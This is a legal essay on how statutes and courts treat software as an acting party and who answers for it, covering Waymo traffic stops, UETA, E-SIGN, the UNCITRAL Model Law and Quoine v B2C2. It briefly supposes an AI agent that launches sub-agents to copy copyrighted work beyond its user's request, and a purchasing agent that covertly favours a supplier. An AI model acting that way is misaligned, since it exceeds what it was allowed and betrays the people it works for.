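# Legal fictions that treat software as the acting party, and who answers for what it does

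## How the law can treat software as an actor

Several bodies of law describe computer programs as doing things that only people and organisations used to do, such as making contracts, driving cars, choosing trades and deciding claims. The people who draft and apply these rules do not believe that a program is a person. They are using a legal fiction, a statement that the law treats as true for a limited purpose although everyone knows that it is false or unproved. Legal fictions are old and often useful, but these create a practical problem. A program owns nothing and cannot be sued or punished, so when the law treats it as the actor, somebody else still has to pay for the damage, explain it and prevent a repeat.

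A traffic stop in San Bruno, California, shows the problem on a small scale. In late September 2025, two police officers there pulled over a car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. It was a driverless Waymo taxi with no one inside. Levenson and Rosenhall reported for the New York Times that the officers used the car's two-way communication system to reach a company representative, who thanked them for the information. The officers did not write a ticket, and the department explained on Facebook that its citation books had no box for "robot".

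A sergeant said in an Associated Press story, carried by Newsday (2025), that the law lets police ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, though they can leave a parking ticket with the vehicle. In the newspaper column *No box for robot*, the court attorney James Mixon (2026) explains the difference by saying that a moving violation is an accusation, which somebody has to receive.

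In Arizona, Levenson and Rosenhall note, police may cite a driverless vehicle just as they would a regular driver. But a car cannot pay a fine, so a person or a firm must. California now has its officers send a notice to the manufacturer instead. Wherever the law treats software as the party that acted, the question is which person or firm must pay, and under what rule.

### What a legal fiction is

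Discussions of legal fictions usually start with a definition by Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who published three articles called "Legal Fictions" in 1930 and 1931. He defined a fiction, as quoted in *Constitutional Fictions*, as either "a statement propounded with a complete or partial consciousness of its falsity" or "a false statement recognized as having utility". Awareness of the falsity distinguishes a fiction from a mistake, and because that awareness is shared, a fiction is not a lie. Drawing on medieval jurists, Oza (2022) adds in *Fictions in Legal Reasoning* that the false assumption affects the outcome of a court case and that the parties may not disprove it.

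In Oza's modern example, a man dies in a car accident a few months before his daughter's birth. A rule gives death benefits to anyone who was the victim's dependant just before the death. The daughter had not yet been born, so the rule gives her nothing. The court assumes that she had already been born and then reasons as it would about any living child. "Dependant" keeps its ordinary meaning, and the insurer cannot defeat the claim by proving when she was actually born.

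Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, thought the whole practice of using legal fictions was corrupt. In a preface he wrote in 1822 for *A Fragment on Government*, he defined a fiction of law as a deliberate falsehood that people tell to steal legislative power they could not or dared not claim openly. *The Conceits of Our Legal Imagination* (Boyte, 2014) quotes another work in which Bentham called fiction "a syphilis, which runs in every vein". Oza finds two arguments in these attacks. The first is that laypeople cannot work out which rules bind them if lawyers state the rules as falsehoods. The second is that a judge who reasons from a pretence can hide the real grounds of the decision from scrutiny.

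The daughter's case holds up fairly well against both complaints, since anyone can see the pretence and that the insurer pays. The second complaint is harder to answer for software, because a judge or an official can write "the system decided" where they ought to give a reason and somebody's name.

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, denied that legal fictions are false. In his view, law attaches consequences to cases and makes no claims about the world. On that view, the court that awards the daughter money is applying a longer rule, which covers both existing dependants and children born later who would have been dependants had the parent lived. Oza replies that no judge or textbook would recognise the longer rule as the law, even if it correctly describes what courts do. An account of a legal system has to include the reasoning its participants use.

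Whoever wins that argument, Kelsen's rewriting is a good test of a rule that names software as the actor. The test is to restate the rule without the fiction, specifying which person bears each consequence. If the result is a complete rule, the fiction was shorthand, but if no person can be specified for some consequence, the fiction was covering a gap and Bentham's objection has some force.

Fuller tolerated legal fictions, but impatiently. He compared them to scaffolding, which builders take down when they have finished. He also doubted that a judge who can state a new rule plainly ever gains by using a fiction instead, in a passage Del Mar quotes in *Recovering legal fictions*. Del Mar defends fictions for the period before anyone can state the rule. A court that lacks evidence the old rule requires can pretend to have it, and later courts can turn the pretence into an explicit rule or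 let it lapse. This is a decent argument for fictions about a new technology, but it works best for those made by judges, who revisit them case by case. A fiction in a statute remains until a legislature changes it.

### Presumptions, definitions and metaphors

A court accepts both presumptions and fictions without proof, but the other side may rebut a presumption. Luft (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, contrasts the presumption of innocence, which lasts until the prosecution proves guilt, with a rule that deemed a child born outside marriage to be unrelated to its father. Biological evidence could not rebut the second rule. It is a deeming clause, a provision under which one thing counts as another. Legislatures usually write fictions as deeming clauses.

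Del Mar adds that a presumption normally reflects some view of what is likely, and a fiction does not. But a presumption can become a fiction. Randy Gordon, in a paper that Del Mar introduces, gives the example of a rule of US securities law that spares investors from proving individually that they relied on a false statement, on the theory that the market price had already absorbed it. The rule began as a presumption, but over some fifteen years no defendant managed to rebut it. Lawyers also sometimes call a fiction a presumption. Jeremiah Smith's *Surviving Fictions* (1918) criticizes the saying that the law presumes everyone to know the law. There is a rule that ignorance is sometimes no excuse, but nobody thinks it likely that people know the law, so the saying describes a fiction. *The Truth And Nothing But The Truth?* (2010) calls the relation between presumptions and fictions still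 controversial, which seems fair.

The difference between presuming and deeming can decide a lawsuit over software. If a statute presumed that a firm had authorised whatever its program did, the firm could bring evidence that it had not. That evidence would be irrelevant if the statute deemed the program's act to be the firm's own.

An ordinary legal definition only sets what a word covers within a statute. A traffic code that defines "vehicle" to include bicycles isn't making a false claim. The US Copyright Act, by contrast, uses a fiction when it says that the employer "is considered the author" of a work that an employee makes for hire. The employer may not have written a line, and "author" elsewhere in copyright law still means the person who created the work. Boyte objects that lawyers have used this fiction for so long that they now take it as a truth about authorship and no longer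 ask what the actual writer is due. Whether a clause is a definition or a fiction depends on the rest of the statute as well as on the clause's verb. A clause defining "operator" to include a computer program would look like a definition, but it would work as a fiction in any code that otherwise requires operators to hold licences and pay fines.

Most metaphors about software have no legal effect. Waymo calls its driving system "the Waymo Driver", but the San Bruno officers looked through the window and found no driver, and the brand name did not change that. A metaphor becomes a fiction when a court or legislature uses it as a premise, but the premise has legal consequences only through a separate rule. In Luft's account of how corporations get their legal capacity, a fiction treats a charitable foundation as a person, though it is not one, and a second rule gives legal capacity to anything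 that is a person, whether really or by fiction. Likewise, "the program is the driver" changes nobody's legal position until another rule settles what follows from being the driver, and for whom.

### Four questions in one verb

"Who did it?" sounds like a single question. In law it is at least four, and the verb "act" runs them together:

- What physically produced the result?
- To whom does the law attribute it? Attribution is the step that links an act or an output to a particular person.
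- Who is liable, meaning who bears the legal consequences, such as damages or a fine?
- Who must explain what happened and put it right? Together with bearing the consequences, this is what accountability means.

With a human driver the answers usually coincide, and nobody notices that there were four. The San Bruno turn pulls them apart.

| | A human driver makes the turn | The Waymo taxi makes the turn, September 2025 |
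|---|---|---|
| What produced it | The driver | The driving system |
| Attribution for a moving violation | The driver | No one |
| Who bears the penalty | The driver | No one |
| Who explains and corrects | The driver | Waymo, by its own choice as far as the ticketing rules went |

Waymo reviewed the stop (last row) and told reporters it had taken "immediate steps to address this". A software correction might well do more for road safety than a fine, since it can reach every car in the fleet. But Waymo had no duty to the officers to make one, and they had no way to check whether it had.

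The law can also hold someone liable without deciding who acted. The owner of a badly parked car, for example, may have to pay even though a friend parked it. A court may also attribute a program's output to a company but award nothing, because the claimant has to prove carelessness and cannot. So a statute that settles attribution may leave the injured person no better off.

### What a rule can do with software

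Rules about software do one of four things with it.

1. They treat it as a tool. Whoever uses the program answers for the result, as someone answers for a car left on a hill with the handbrake off. This needs no fiction.
2. They give its output legal effect. A ticket from a parking machine entitles a driver to park although no attendant looked at it. The rule has no need to say that the machine decided anything.
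3. They name the software as the actor and make a person bear the consequences. The program is "the driver", and the fine goes to the company that runs it.
4. They name the software as the actor and stop there.

Most of the difficulty today is with the tool rule. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs outside contract, is built for either a simple instrument under somebody's control or an independent person who can answer in court. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that modern AI is neither, because it works too independently for its user to count as controlling each step, yet it remains property, without rights or duties of its own. This is why it is tempting to call the software the actor, and why it matters so much whether the law also names a person to answer for it or stops there.

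The rule to watch for is one that names software as the actor without saying who answers for what it does. Because the sentence has a subject and a verb, a reader can easily assume that it settles responsibility. Kelsen's rewriting makes the omission obvious. Another rule, such as one on negligence or defective products, may still apply to a firm that the clause leaves out. Sometimes the omission is harmless, as when a database field records only which program produced an entry. It becomes dangerous when a person who would otherwise have had to answer can cite the clause to argue that the law holds the software responsible instead.

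### Older actors that could not answer for themselves

The law has dealt before with actors that were not legal persons, or that nobody could sue in the ordinary way. The source of the money used to pay claims is more instructive than the theories behind these older rules, which vary a good deal.

Roman slaves were human beings whom the law denied legal personhood, yet they ran businesses and made deals. A master could give a slave a *peculium*, a fund or property to manage. Mukherjee and Chang describe the lawsuits that Roman magistrates allowed creditors to bring over a slave's deals. If the master had directly ordered the deal, he was liable in full. If the deal merely related to managing the fund, the creditor could sue the master only up to the fund's value, so a creditor owed 1,000 against a *peculium* worth 300 would recover at most 300. The master paid in both cases, but the cap divided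 the risk of deals he had not ordered between him, since he chose how much to entrust to the slave, and the creditor, who chose to deal with the slave.

Under English law, an object that had caused a person's death was called a deodand, and its owner forfeited it to the Crown. The name comes from the Latin for a thing to be given to God, and the Crown was supposed to put the proceeds to pious uses. The victim's family received nothing from the forfeiture. Bentham, who wrote a paper against the practice, pointed out that if a man's wagon ran over his own child, the man lost the wagon as well.

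Railways brought the deodand back from near disuse. Mixon recounts that after a decision of 1808, relatives had no civil claim for the loss that a death itself caused them, so coroners' juries began placing enormous values on locomotives that had killed people. In 1846 Parliament abolished the deodand and let families sue the wrongdoer, which in railway cases meant the company. The company had already been paying as the locomotive's owner, but the money now went to the families, who had to prove that someone had done wrong, not just that a thing had caused the death.

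Maritime law still allows a claimant to name a ship itself as the defendant. The court seizes the ship and can sell it to pay the claim, unless the owner puts up security to get it released. The money comes out of the owner's property, but if the owner stays out of the case, the claimant normally can't collect more than the ship's value. This suits shipping because the owner may be on another continent while the ship is in the harbour. Forfeiture cases against other objects work similarly. They rest on the fiction that the object itself was bad, according to an abstract by the legal scholar Nancy Knauer, reprinted in Turtle Talk's *Knauer on Legal Fictions and Juristic Truth* (2009).

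Unlike the others, a corporation pays its own damages. Luft traces the phrase *persona ficta*, a fictitious person, to Pope Innocent IV in the thirteenth century, though Del Mar would call legal personality artificial rather than false. A company can own property, make contracts and be sued. Courts attribute to it what its employees do in the course of their work and, for some purposes, what its senior officers intend. Damages come out of the company's own assets, which are built up from shareholders' investments and earnings, and the shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they put in. A rule can therefore make the corporation alone liable and the claimant can still collect, provided the company has assets. Mukherjee and Chang note that lawyers still argue over whether fines can really punish an entity with no body to imprison.

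In Mixon's two Greek examples, nobody pays compensation. On the island of Thasos, a statue fell and killed a man, his sons prosecuted it for murder, and the Thasians sank it in the sea. Classical Athens had a court that tried stones and other objects that had killed someone, but only when no human culprit could be found, and its remedy was to cast the object beyond the city's borders. Mixon thinks this was sensible, given that the Athenians believed the death had polluted the city. A rule that names software as the actor without naming anyone to pay also leaves the victim uncompensated, and it lacks the religious purpose that the Athenian court served. Software has no fund like the *peculium* unless somebody sets one up, and seizing a copy of a program takes little from a firm that can make another.

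### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" in current AI adds further confusion. In computing, an AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little human supervision. Mukherjee and Chang observe that by 2026 a single instruction to a commercial coding tool could start a team of such agents. They imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. To get the material, the agent designs and launches other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted work, although the user never asked for that.

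In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under that principal's control. Software does not meet this definition because it is not a person and cannot agree to anything. It also cannot owe the duty of loyalty that comes with the role. Calling a program an "agent" in the computing sense does not make its user a principal.

The mix-up matters most when an agent goes beyond its instructions. If a human buying agent orders goods without authority, the principal can often refuse the contract, but the seller can usually sue the agent for claiming authority that did not exist. If the principal is bound anyway because the agent appeared to have authority, the principal can sue the agent for disobeying. Both claims are worthless when the agent is a program. Anyone who applies agency law to AI agents by analogy therefore has to find another defendant to replace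 the human agent. Otherwise, the user can still argue that the agent exceeded its authority, leaving the seller with nobody to sue.

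## Electronic agents: contracts formed without human review

Courts enforce a contract because each side has shown the other that it agrees, one by making an offer and the other by accepting it. Firms began automating this exchange decades ago. Under electronic data interchange, a carmaker's system would send a standard-form order to a supplier's system when parts ran low, and the supplier's system would confirm the order and start the shipment. No human was thinking about the contract when it was formed, so a firm that regretted the deal could argue that nobody had agreed to it.

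Suppose a chain of hardware stores uses an AI agent to buy stock. A manager has instructed it to keep the stores supplied for the spring and to spend no more than $10,000 on any order. At 2 a.m. it contacts a paint wholesaler, whose own AI agent quotes prices and takes orders. The two systems exchange a few messages, the price drops from $20 a tin to $18, and the purchasing agent orders 400 tins for $7,200. The sales agent confirms the order while everyone at both firms is asleep. By morning another supplier is offering the same paint at $15, and the chain wants to get out of the deal.

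The chain can argue that there is no contract because nobody agreed to one at 2 a.m. It can also argue that the software made the contract and the chain did not. Electronic-commerce statutes address the first argument in the provision that mentions electronic agents, and the second in a separate provision that determines who the buyer is.

### The American provisions

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for the states to adopt. Forty-nine of the 50 states have done so, according to the think tank Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. UETA removes legal obstacles to electronic records and signatures but leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, though a court can infer that agreement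 from the circumstances. Two firms that both put trading software online would have trouble denying that they had agreed.

Section 2(6) defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses "independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records", without review or action by an individual. "Independently" means only that no person is checking. Both agents in the paint deal qualify, and so would a reordering script from the 1990s. The rules for automated transactions would still apply if a clerk at the wholesaler had approved the order by hand, because only one side has to act without review. The commissioners' official comment calls the electronic agent a tool and adds that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results, since the tool has no will of its own.

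Section 9 identifies the party by attributing an electronic record, such as the purchase order, to a person "if it was the act of the person". This wording is nearly circular on its own and doesn't mention programs, but the comment explains that a person's acts include what their human agents and electronic agent do. The commissioners wanted to prevent anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of the person operating or programming it. One of their illustrations closely resembles the overnight order. A computer programmed to buy goods when it receives certain inventory data issues a purchase order bearing its owner's name, and the order is attributable to the owner.

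Legislatures enact the sections of a uniform act, while courts use the comments as guidance. The statutory text therefore settles less than one might expect, and the commissioners stress that section 9 leaves the existing rules of attribution unchanged. The section does allow the wholesaler to prove its case with any kind of evidence, including passwords or other security procedures, which would matter if the chain blamed a hacker. The wholesaler does not have to show that anyone at the chain knew about the order.

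Section 14 validates the contract. Two electronic agents can form one "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A separate paragraph covers a program dealing with a human, such as a shopper on a website. Massachusetts enacted this language word for word (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). The chain's argument that nobody was awake to agree therefore fails. The commissioners wrote that "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine", so the chain supplied the required agreement when it set up the purchasing agent and put it to work.

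But the section provides only that a contract *may* result. A court must still find an offer, an acceptance and reasonably definite terms under ordinary contract law. If the wholesaler's agent had merely sent a price list, there would be no contract.

The wholesaler needs section 9 to identify the chain as the buyer, which section 14 alone would not do even if the contract were valid. It also needs section 14, because the chain could otherwise still argue that an order nobody had thought about could not amount to agreement.

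Congress put both points into one sentence in the E-SIGN Act of 2000. Under section 7001(h), in govinfo's official text, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because electronic agents took part in making it, so long as each agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The protection therefore depends on there being a person who answers for the program. The section contains no test for finding that person, so a court has to get one from other law. Usually that will be state law, and a state that has adopted the 1999 text of UETA can let it displace the federal rule for state-law purposes. In most of the country, then, UETA governs the paint deal.

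### Why the program is not an agent at law

Despite the name, an electronic agent is not an agent at law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of American agency law, and courts often follow it although it is not a statute. In section 1.04, comment e, the Institute took the position that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" (quoted in Powell, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). Both roles require a person, meaning an individual or body that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties. A corporation qualifies, but a dog or a piece of purchasing software does not. The Institute classed such software among the "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

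The law professor Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares an electronic agent to a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, agency law treats the user like the user of any other faulty machine. DeMott contrasts this with an employee on a "frolic". A delivery driver who abandons the route to visit a friend and hits a cyclist on the way may have stepped outside the job, in which case the employer is not liable for the accident. The user of a program cannot make this argument, so treating the program as a tool is harsher on the user in this respect than treating it as an employee would be.

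The chain also loses the means that agency law provides for controlling an agent, which Desai and Riedl (2026) describe in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. A human agent has to consent to the role and work out the limits of their authority, including unstated ones. In one of the paper's examples, a boss asks an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, though other services would have cost $100 or $75. The boss has to reimburse the $150 because the job was urgent and came with no further directions, so the assistant could reasonably believe that the boss would approve. An assistant who chartered a plane would probably have to pay for it.

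The duty of loyalty requires an agent to put the principal's interests ahead of their own, so the principal does not have to list every forbidden act. An agent who breaks this duty can lose pay and owe damages, sometimes punitive ones. Desai and Riedl point out that such penalties work on people who fear them, and that software does not fear them. The purchasing agent might, for example, favour the paint wholesaler because the company that built the software earns a commission there. A human buyer who secretly took that commission might have to hand it over to the chain, but the program has nothing to hand over, so the chain would have to look for a claim against the company that supplied it.

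Limits on authority protect principals against outsiders as well. DeMott discusses *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), in which a man used an email address that Recovery Express had given him to arrange to buy old railcars for scrap. His check for $115,757.36 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court ruled for Recovery Express because an email address alone did not make it reasonable to believe that he could commit the company to such a purchase. Otherwise, a night watchman with an email account could sign the same contracts as the president. If the company's own purchasing software had placed the order, this defence would have been much harder to make, because there would have been no separate person whose authority the seller should have checked.

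The same goes for the manager's $10,000 limit. If the purchasing agent had exceeded it by ordering $12,000 worth of paint, the order would still have come from the chain's tool, and the chain would have to seek relief under the rules on mistake, which the next section covers.

Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms that engineers should design against. They do not want courts to fill these gaps by treating software as a human agent. Some engineering safeguards may work better than the legal rules they replace. A seller dealing with a human agent largely has to trust the agent to be honest about who the principal is and how far the agent's authority goes. Two computer systems can settle both points before any order goes through. If the chain registered its $10,000 limit with the wholesaler's ordering system, that system could reject a $12,000 order.

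Loyalty is harder to replace. Desai and Riedl argue that developers should make it part of alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as people want. The goal is sensible, but loyalty is much harder to verify than a spending cap. The chain can test a cap in an afternoon by trying to exceed it. To find out whether a model has been slightly favouring one supplier, the chain would need a reason to look and a long run of purchases to study.

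### The UN Model Law

American drafters in 1999 mostly had in mind firms that ran their own ordering programs. A firm today is more likely to rent an agent from a company that runs it, perhaps using a model that a third company trained. The commissioners' phrase about the person "operating or programing" the machine is not much help when the operator and the programmer are different people.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) prepared its Model Law on Automated Contracting with contracts formed without human review in mind. The project grew out of exploratory work that the Commission ordered in 2018, after the Czech government proposed that it follow legal developments in AI and "smart contracts", programs that carry out a contract's terms automatically. A working group spent three sessions on the text in 2022 and 2023. It began with a set of principles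 and later had them recast as legislative provisions, which the Commission adopted in July 2024. The Model Law covers systems whether or not they always give the same output for the same input, so it includes current AI agents.

Article 5 corresponds to UETA's section 14. A court may not deny validity to a contract on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened in the steps that formed it. The same protection extends to single steps, such as an offer or a notice of termination. Parties can still object on other grounds. If the chain and the wholesaler had previously agreed that a manager must sign every order above $5,000, article 5 would not make an unsigned order for $7,200 valid.

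One paragraph of article 5 is optional. It covers contracts that software performs but did not necessarily form. Such a rule was wanted in some legal systems, but in others it might have implied that automatically performed contracts were invalid without it.

Throughout the text, what automated systems do is called an "action", never a "decision". UNCITRAL explains in its guide that "decision" would have implied an independent will. On UNCITRAL's account, the system generates the outcome of a decision-making process, and the decision-maker is whoever deployed that process. The text also avoids "autonomous" for this reason. The wording can seem odd, since an insurer's automated rejection of a claim counts as an action although most people would call it a decision. But it makes it harder for the insurer to tell the customer that the system decided. "Action" is also broader, covering any operation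 on which a party may want to rely, including opening a pipeline valve to make a delivery.

Article 7 finds the person behind the action:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure governs between them.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".
3. Nobody can defeat attribution solely by showing that the outcome was unexpected.
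4. Other law decides what legal consequences follow.

Article 7 always attributes what an automated system does to a person, not to the system itself. The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The older attribution rules in UNCITRAL's 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce dealt instead with whether a message came from the named sender or from somebody else, such as an impostor.

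| | Validates the overnight contract | Finds the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| UETA | Section 14 | Section 9, read with its comment |
| E-SIGN | Section 7001(h) | Other law, usually state law |
| UN Model Law | Article 5 | Article 7 |

### Finding the person who uses the system

The drafters chose the word "uses" deliberately. Early in the project, they considered requiring the party who operates a system to ensure that it complied with the law. But the operator may be a platform with no interest in the contract, so they focused on the contracting parties instead.

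The user is the person with the strongest link to the particular action. A court identifies that person objectively and need not determine what anybody knew or intended. UNCITRAL lists factors that may matter: who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and the action, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties.

In the paint deal as described so far, the order is the chain's on every one of these factors, because the chain deployed the purchasing agent, set its budget and was going to sell the paint. The confirmation is the wholesaler's for similar reasons.

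Suppose both firms trade on an online marketplace, and the marketplace company runs a single AI system that buys for some customers and sells for others. The company controls the model and can change it overnight, which gives it a strong claim to be the user. But the chain switched the service on, chose the products and set the limit, and it gets the paint while the marketplace gets a fee. The contract is also a plain sale of paint to a business that sells paint. A court should attribute the order to the chain and the confirmation to the wholesaler, even though one system produced both. It can do so because, under the words "for that purpose", the court must look at the use behind each action rather than at the system as a whole. If the marketplace company used the same system to buy paint for its own warehouse, it would be the user for that order.

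The chain might instead hire a purchasing consultant who runs the software agent for several clients. The consultant may well be the user under article 7. Because the consultant is a person who can be an agent in law, ordinary agency rules decide whether the order binds the chain. The chain's relationship with the consultant has all the protections missing between a firm and its software, including loyalty and limits on authority.

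The list does not assign weights to the factors. It works well when most of them point to the same firm, but it will give less guidance if, say, a platform selects the supplier, sets the price and takes most of the profit, while its customer has done little more than open an account. To address this, UNCITRAL encourages the parties to agree on attribution in advance, as paragraph 1 allows, though a small customer will usually have to accept the platform's terms.

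### Why attribution does not settle liability

Attributing the order to the chain does not necessarily mean that the chain owes $7,200. The contract might be void, or the wholesaler might fail to deliver. The chain might also avoid liability under the rules on mistake or under article 8 of the Model Law, an optional provision on unexpected actions. UNCITRAL describes attribution as ordinarily a preliminary step toward liability.

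The reason for the separation was practical. Countries differ on mistake, on excuses for non-performance and on what a party must have known or intended, and a UN text that tried to harmonise all of this would have had little chance of adoption. The drafters discussed a suggestion that a court could find a user's intention or knowledge in how the system was designed and put into operation, which is close to the American commissioners' view that intention flows from programming and use. They left state of mind to judges because the existing requirements vary so much.

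The separation also preserves the user's other claims. The Model Law does not deal with the relationship between the chain and the provider of its purchasing agent, so the chain can be the buyer in its dealings with the wholesaler and still have a claim against the provider for a badly designed product.

Under Article 10, unless the law provides otherwise, a party cannot avoid the consequences of breaking a legal rule on the sole ground that it used an automated system. If the law requires a hazard notice with every sale of a certain solvent and a wholesaler's electronic agent leaves it out, the wholesaler faces the same penalty as if a clerk had forgotten it. The article also covers breach of contract, so the wholesaler cannot excuse a missing delivery by blaming its dispatch software. The drafters had an early plan to impose a duty on operators, and this rule is all that remains of it.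 The rule is less ambitious because it adds no duty to test or supervise the system, but it applies to whatever duties the party already had.

### Adoption and the draft model terms

The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to all states in December 2024. A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. More than 90 states had enacted the 1996 predecessor by the time the new law was adopted. The guide to the new law names no enacting state, but UNCITRAL completed the guide soon after the adoption.

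In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) write that legislation will probably be slow because legislators have more pressing business. They are drafting contract terms that firms can adopt in the meantime, in a joint project of UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI), which develops proposals for European law. Their version of May 28, 2026 is a working draft that ELI's governing bodies have not approved. The terms are for dealings between businesses, which could include them in a long-term supply agreement or the rules of an online marketplace.

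If the chain and the wholesaler had adopted these terms, each would have promised not to contest a contract solely because no human supervised the system that made it. A private promise cannot make an invalid contract valid, as the drafters acknowledge, but it does stop the chain from raising the 2 a.m. argument. Each firm would also bear the legal effects of what its system does on its behalf. The firms could restrict the terms to approved systems and agree, for example, that a firm using any other system must compensate the other for resulting losses.

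The difficult part is an "unexpected outcome". The draft offers three definitions, which measure the outcome against the limits in the contract, against what the parties could reasonably expect, or against the settings that the user chose. The choice matters to the wholesaler, which can read the contract but may have no way of seeing the chain's settings. There are then four versions of what happens next:

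| Option | Effect of an unexpected outcome on the firm using the system |
|---|---|
| A | It does not bear the legal effects |
| B | It may object promptly, and both firms then review the action and may agree to set it aside |
| C | It must give prompt notice that it rejects the action, or it may give notice that it accepts |
| D | It must give prompt notice that it rejects the action, and otherwise bears the effects |

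None of these options would help the chain with this order. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner distinguish unexpected outcomes from merely unwanted ones. The purchase of 400 tins at $18 was within the budget, so it is only unwanted. The options would matter if the system had bought 4,000 tins.

Option C looks the most generous to the firm using the system. The chain could compare the price with the morning's market before deciding whether to keep the 4,000 tins, while the wholesaler waited. The draft also leaves open what happens under option C if the chain gives no notice. Under option D, a chain that gives no notice is held to the order, and this seems safer for a seller of goods with volatile prices. Option B protects the seller most, since the chain can get out of the order only if the wholesaler agrees, but for that reason it may give the chain little more than it could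 get by asking the wholesaler to cancel.

These options do not contradict article 7, under which an unexpected outcome is no reason to deny attribution. The 4,000-tin order would still be the chain's. The firms would only have agreed between themselves who bears its effects, so a haulage company that the wholesaler had already hired would keep its claim to payment.

### A fiction or only a label?

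There is a strong case that "electronic agent" is a mere label, since UETA attaches none of the consequences of agency law to it. An electronic agent owes no duties and has no authority to exceed, and somebody else bears every consequence of what it does. Every section would work the same if "computer program" replaced the phrase. The rule also easily passes Kelsen's test, which is whether it can be restated without the fiction: a firm that uses a program to make contracts is a party to those contracts, provided that ordinary contract law would recognise them.

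The stronger argument for a fiction concerns the chain's intention. The manager never thought about this wholesaler or a price of $18, so treating the manager's instructions as agreement to this particular contract assumes a state of mind that everyone knows did not exist. Defenders of the label view can reply that contract law seldom depends on what a party actually thought. The usual test is what the party's conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side, and courts regularly hold people to online terms that they accepted with a click and never read. A firm that connects a purchasing agent to its account and lets it order from suppliers conveys fairly clearly that it will honour the orders.

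This reply works very well for a reordering script, where the firm has fixed the product, the quantity and the price range in advance. It is somewhat weaker for an AI agent that bargains. A customer who clicks without reading could have read the terms, but the manager who switched on the purchasing agent could not have, because the terms did not yet exist. The commissioners wrote UETA in 1999 for programs that stay within preset instructions, but noted that later systems might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", in which case courts could interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. UNCITRAL reports that advances in AI have revived the question of whether the output of an unpredictable system can properly count as an expression of its user's will.

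Powell argues that agency law should stop classifying autonomous systems as tools and recognise them as persons, either directly or through a company that the system controls. The Institute called programs instrumentalities only "at present", and Powell reads this as referring to automated systems that follow their programming, not autonomous ones that cope with events nobody planned for. If the law recognised the purchasing agent as a person, it could be a real legal agent with its own authority, which would end the pretence about the manager's intention.

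It would also bring back the problem of agents exceeding their authority. If the chain could disown a $12,000 order on that ground, the wholesaler could pursue only the software, or a company holding whatever assets someone had chosen to put into it. Under the tool rule, the manager may be treated as having agreed to more than they did, but the wholesaler has a claim against the chain, which has stores and a bank account.

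## Mistakes and unintended contracts made by software

Treating the user of a program as the contracting party works well when the program does roughly what the user wanted, but is harder to accept when the program agrees to something absurd. Common-law courts release people from some mistaken contracts, usually depending on what the other party knew. A shopkeeper who writes $5 on a price tag instead of $500 can generally escape the sale if the customer noticed the mistake and said nothing. When two programs make a deal, nobody on either side knows about it when it is made, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts and at what moment.

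### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

The best-known judgment on this question is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2, an English company, traded on it using its own software. Both were market makers, firms that keep a market supplied with offers to buy and sell. Quoine did about 98% of the market-making, using a program that set its orders based on prices it collected from other exchanges.

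On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update this program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade Ether (ETH) for Bitcoin (BTC). Nobody noticed, because the alert for such failures was off. Over the next six days the existing orders ran out, and on April 19 two other programs reacted to the nearly empty market.

The first was Quoine's own platform. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and Mr Tomita, had borrowed ETH from Quoine. The platform valued their positions using the few remaining orders, calculated that the customers might be unable to repay, and automatically placed orders to buy ETH for them at the best available price.

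The second was B2C2's trading program, which normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. It now used a fallback price of 10 BTC for 1 ETH. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the program, had added this price so that the program would keep running if it found too few orders.

The going rate was about 0.04 BTC per ETH. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ETH, worth about 12 BTC at that rate, and received about 3,092 BTC. The platform did not check whether the buyers could pay. Pulsar, one of the buyers, had about 13.5 BTC, and the platform spent about 3,000 BTC on its behalf.

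The next morning B2C2 sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the BTC back. B2C2 sued for breach of contract because Quoine's terms made filled orders irreversible. Quoine pointed to a statement on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine had never properly notified users of this as a term. Quoine's main defence was that the trades were invalid because the buyers had entered them by mistake.

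B2C2 won its contract claim at trial and again on appeal, by four judges to one. It lost a separate claim that Quoine held the BTC on trust. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to hand over the BTC, whose price had risen sharply by then, and left damages for a later hearing.

### The programmer's state of mind

Under Singapore law, when only one party is mistaken about a term, the contract is void if the other party actually knows of the mistake. If the other party merely should have known, a court may set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unconscionably.

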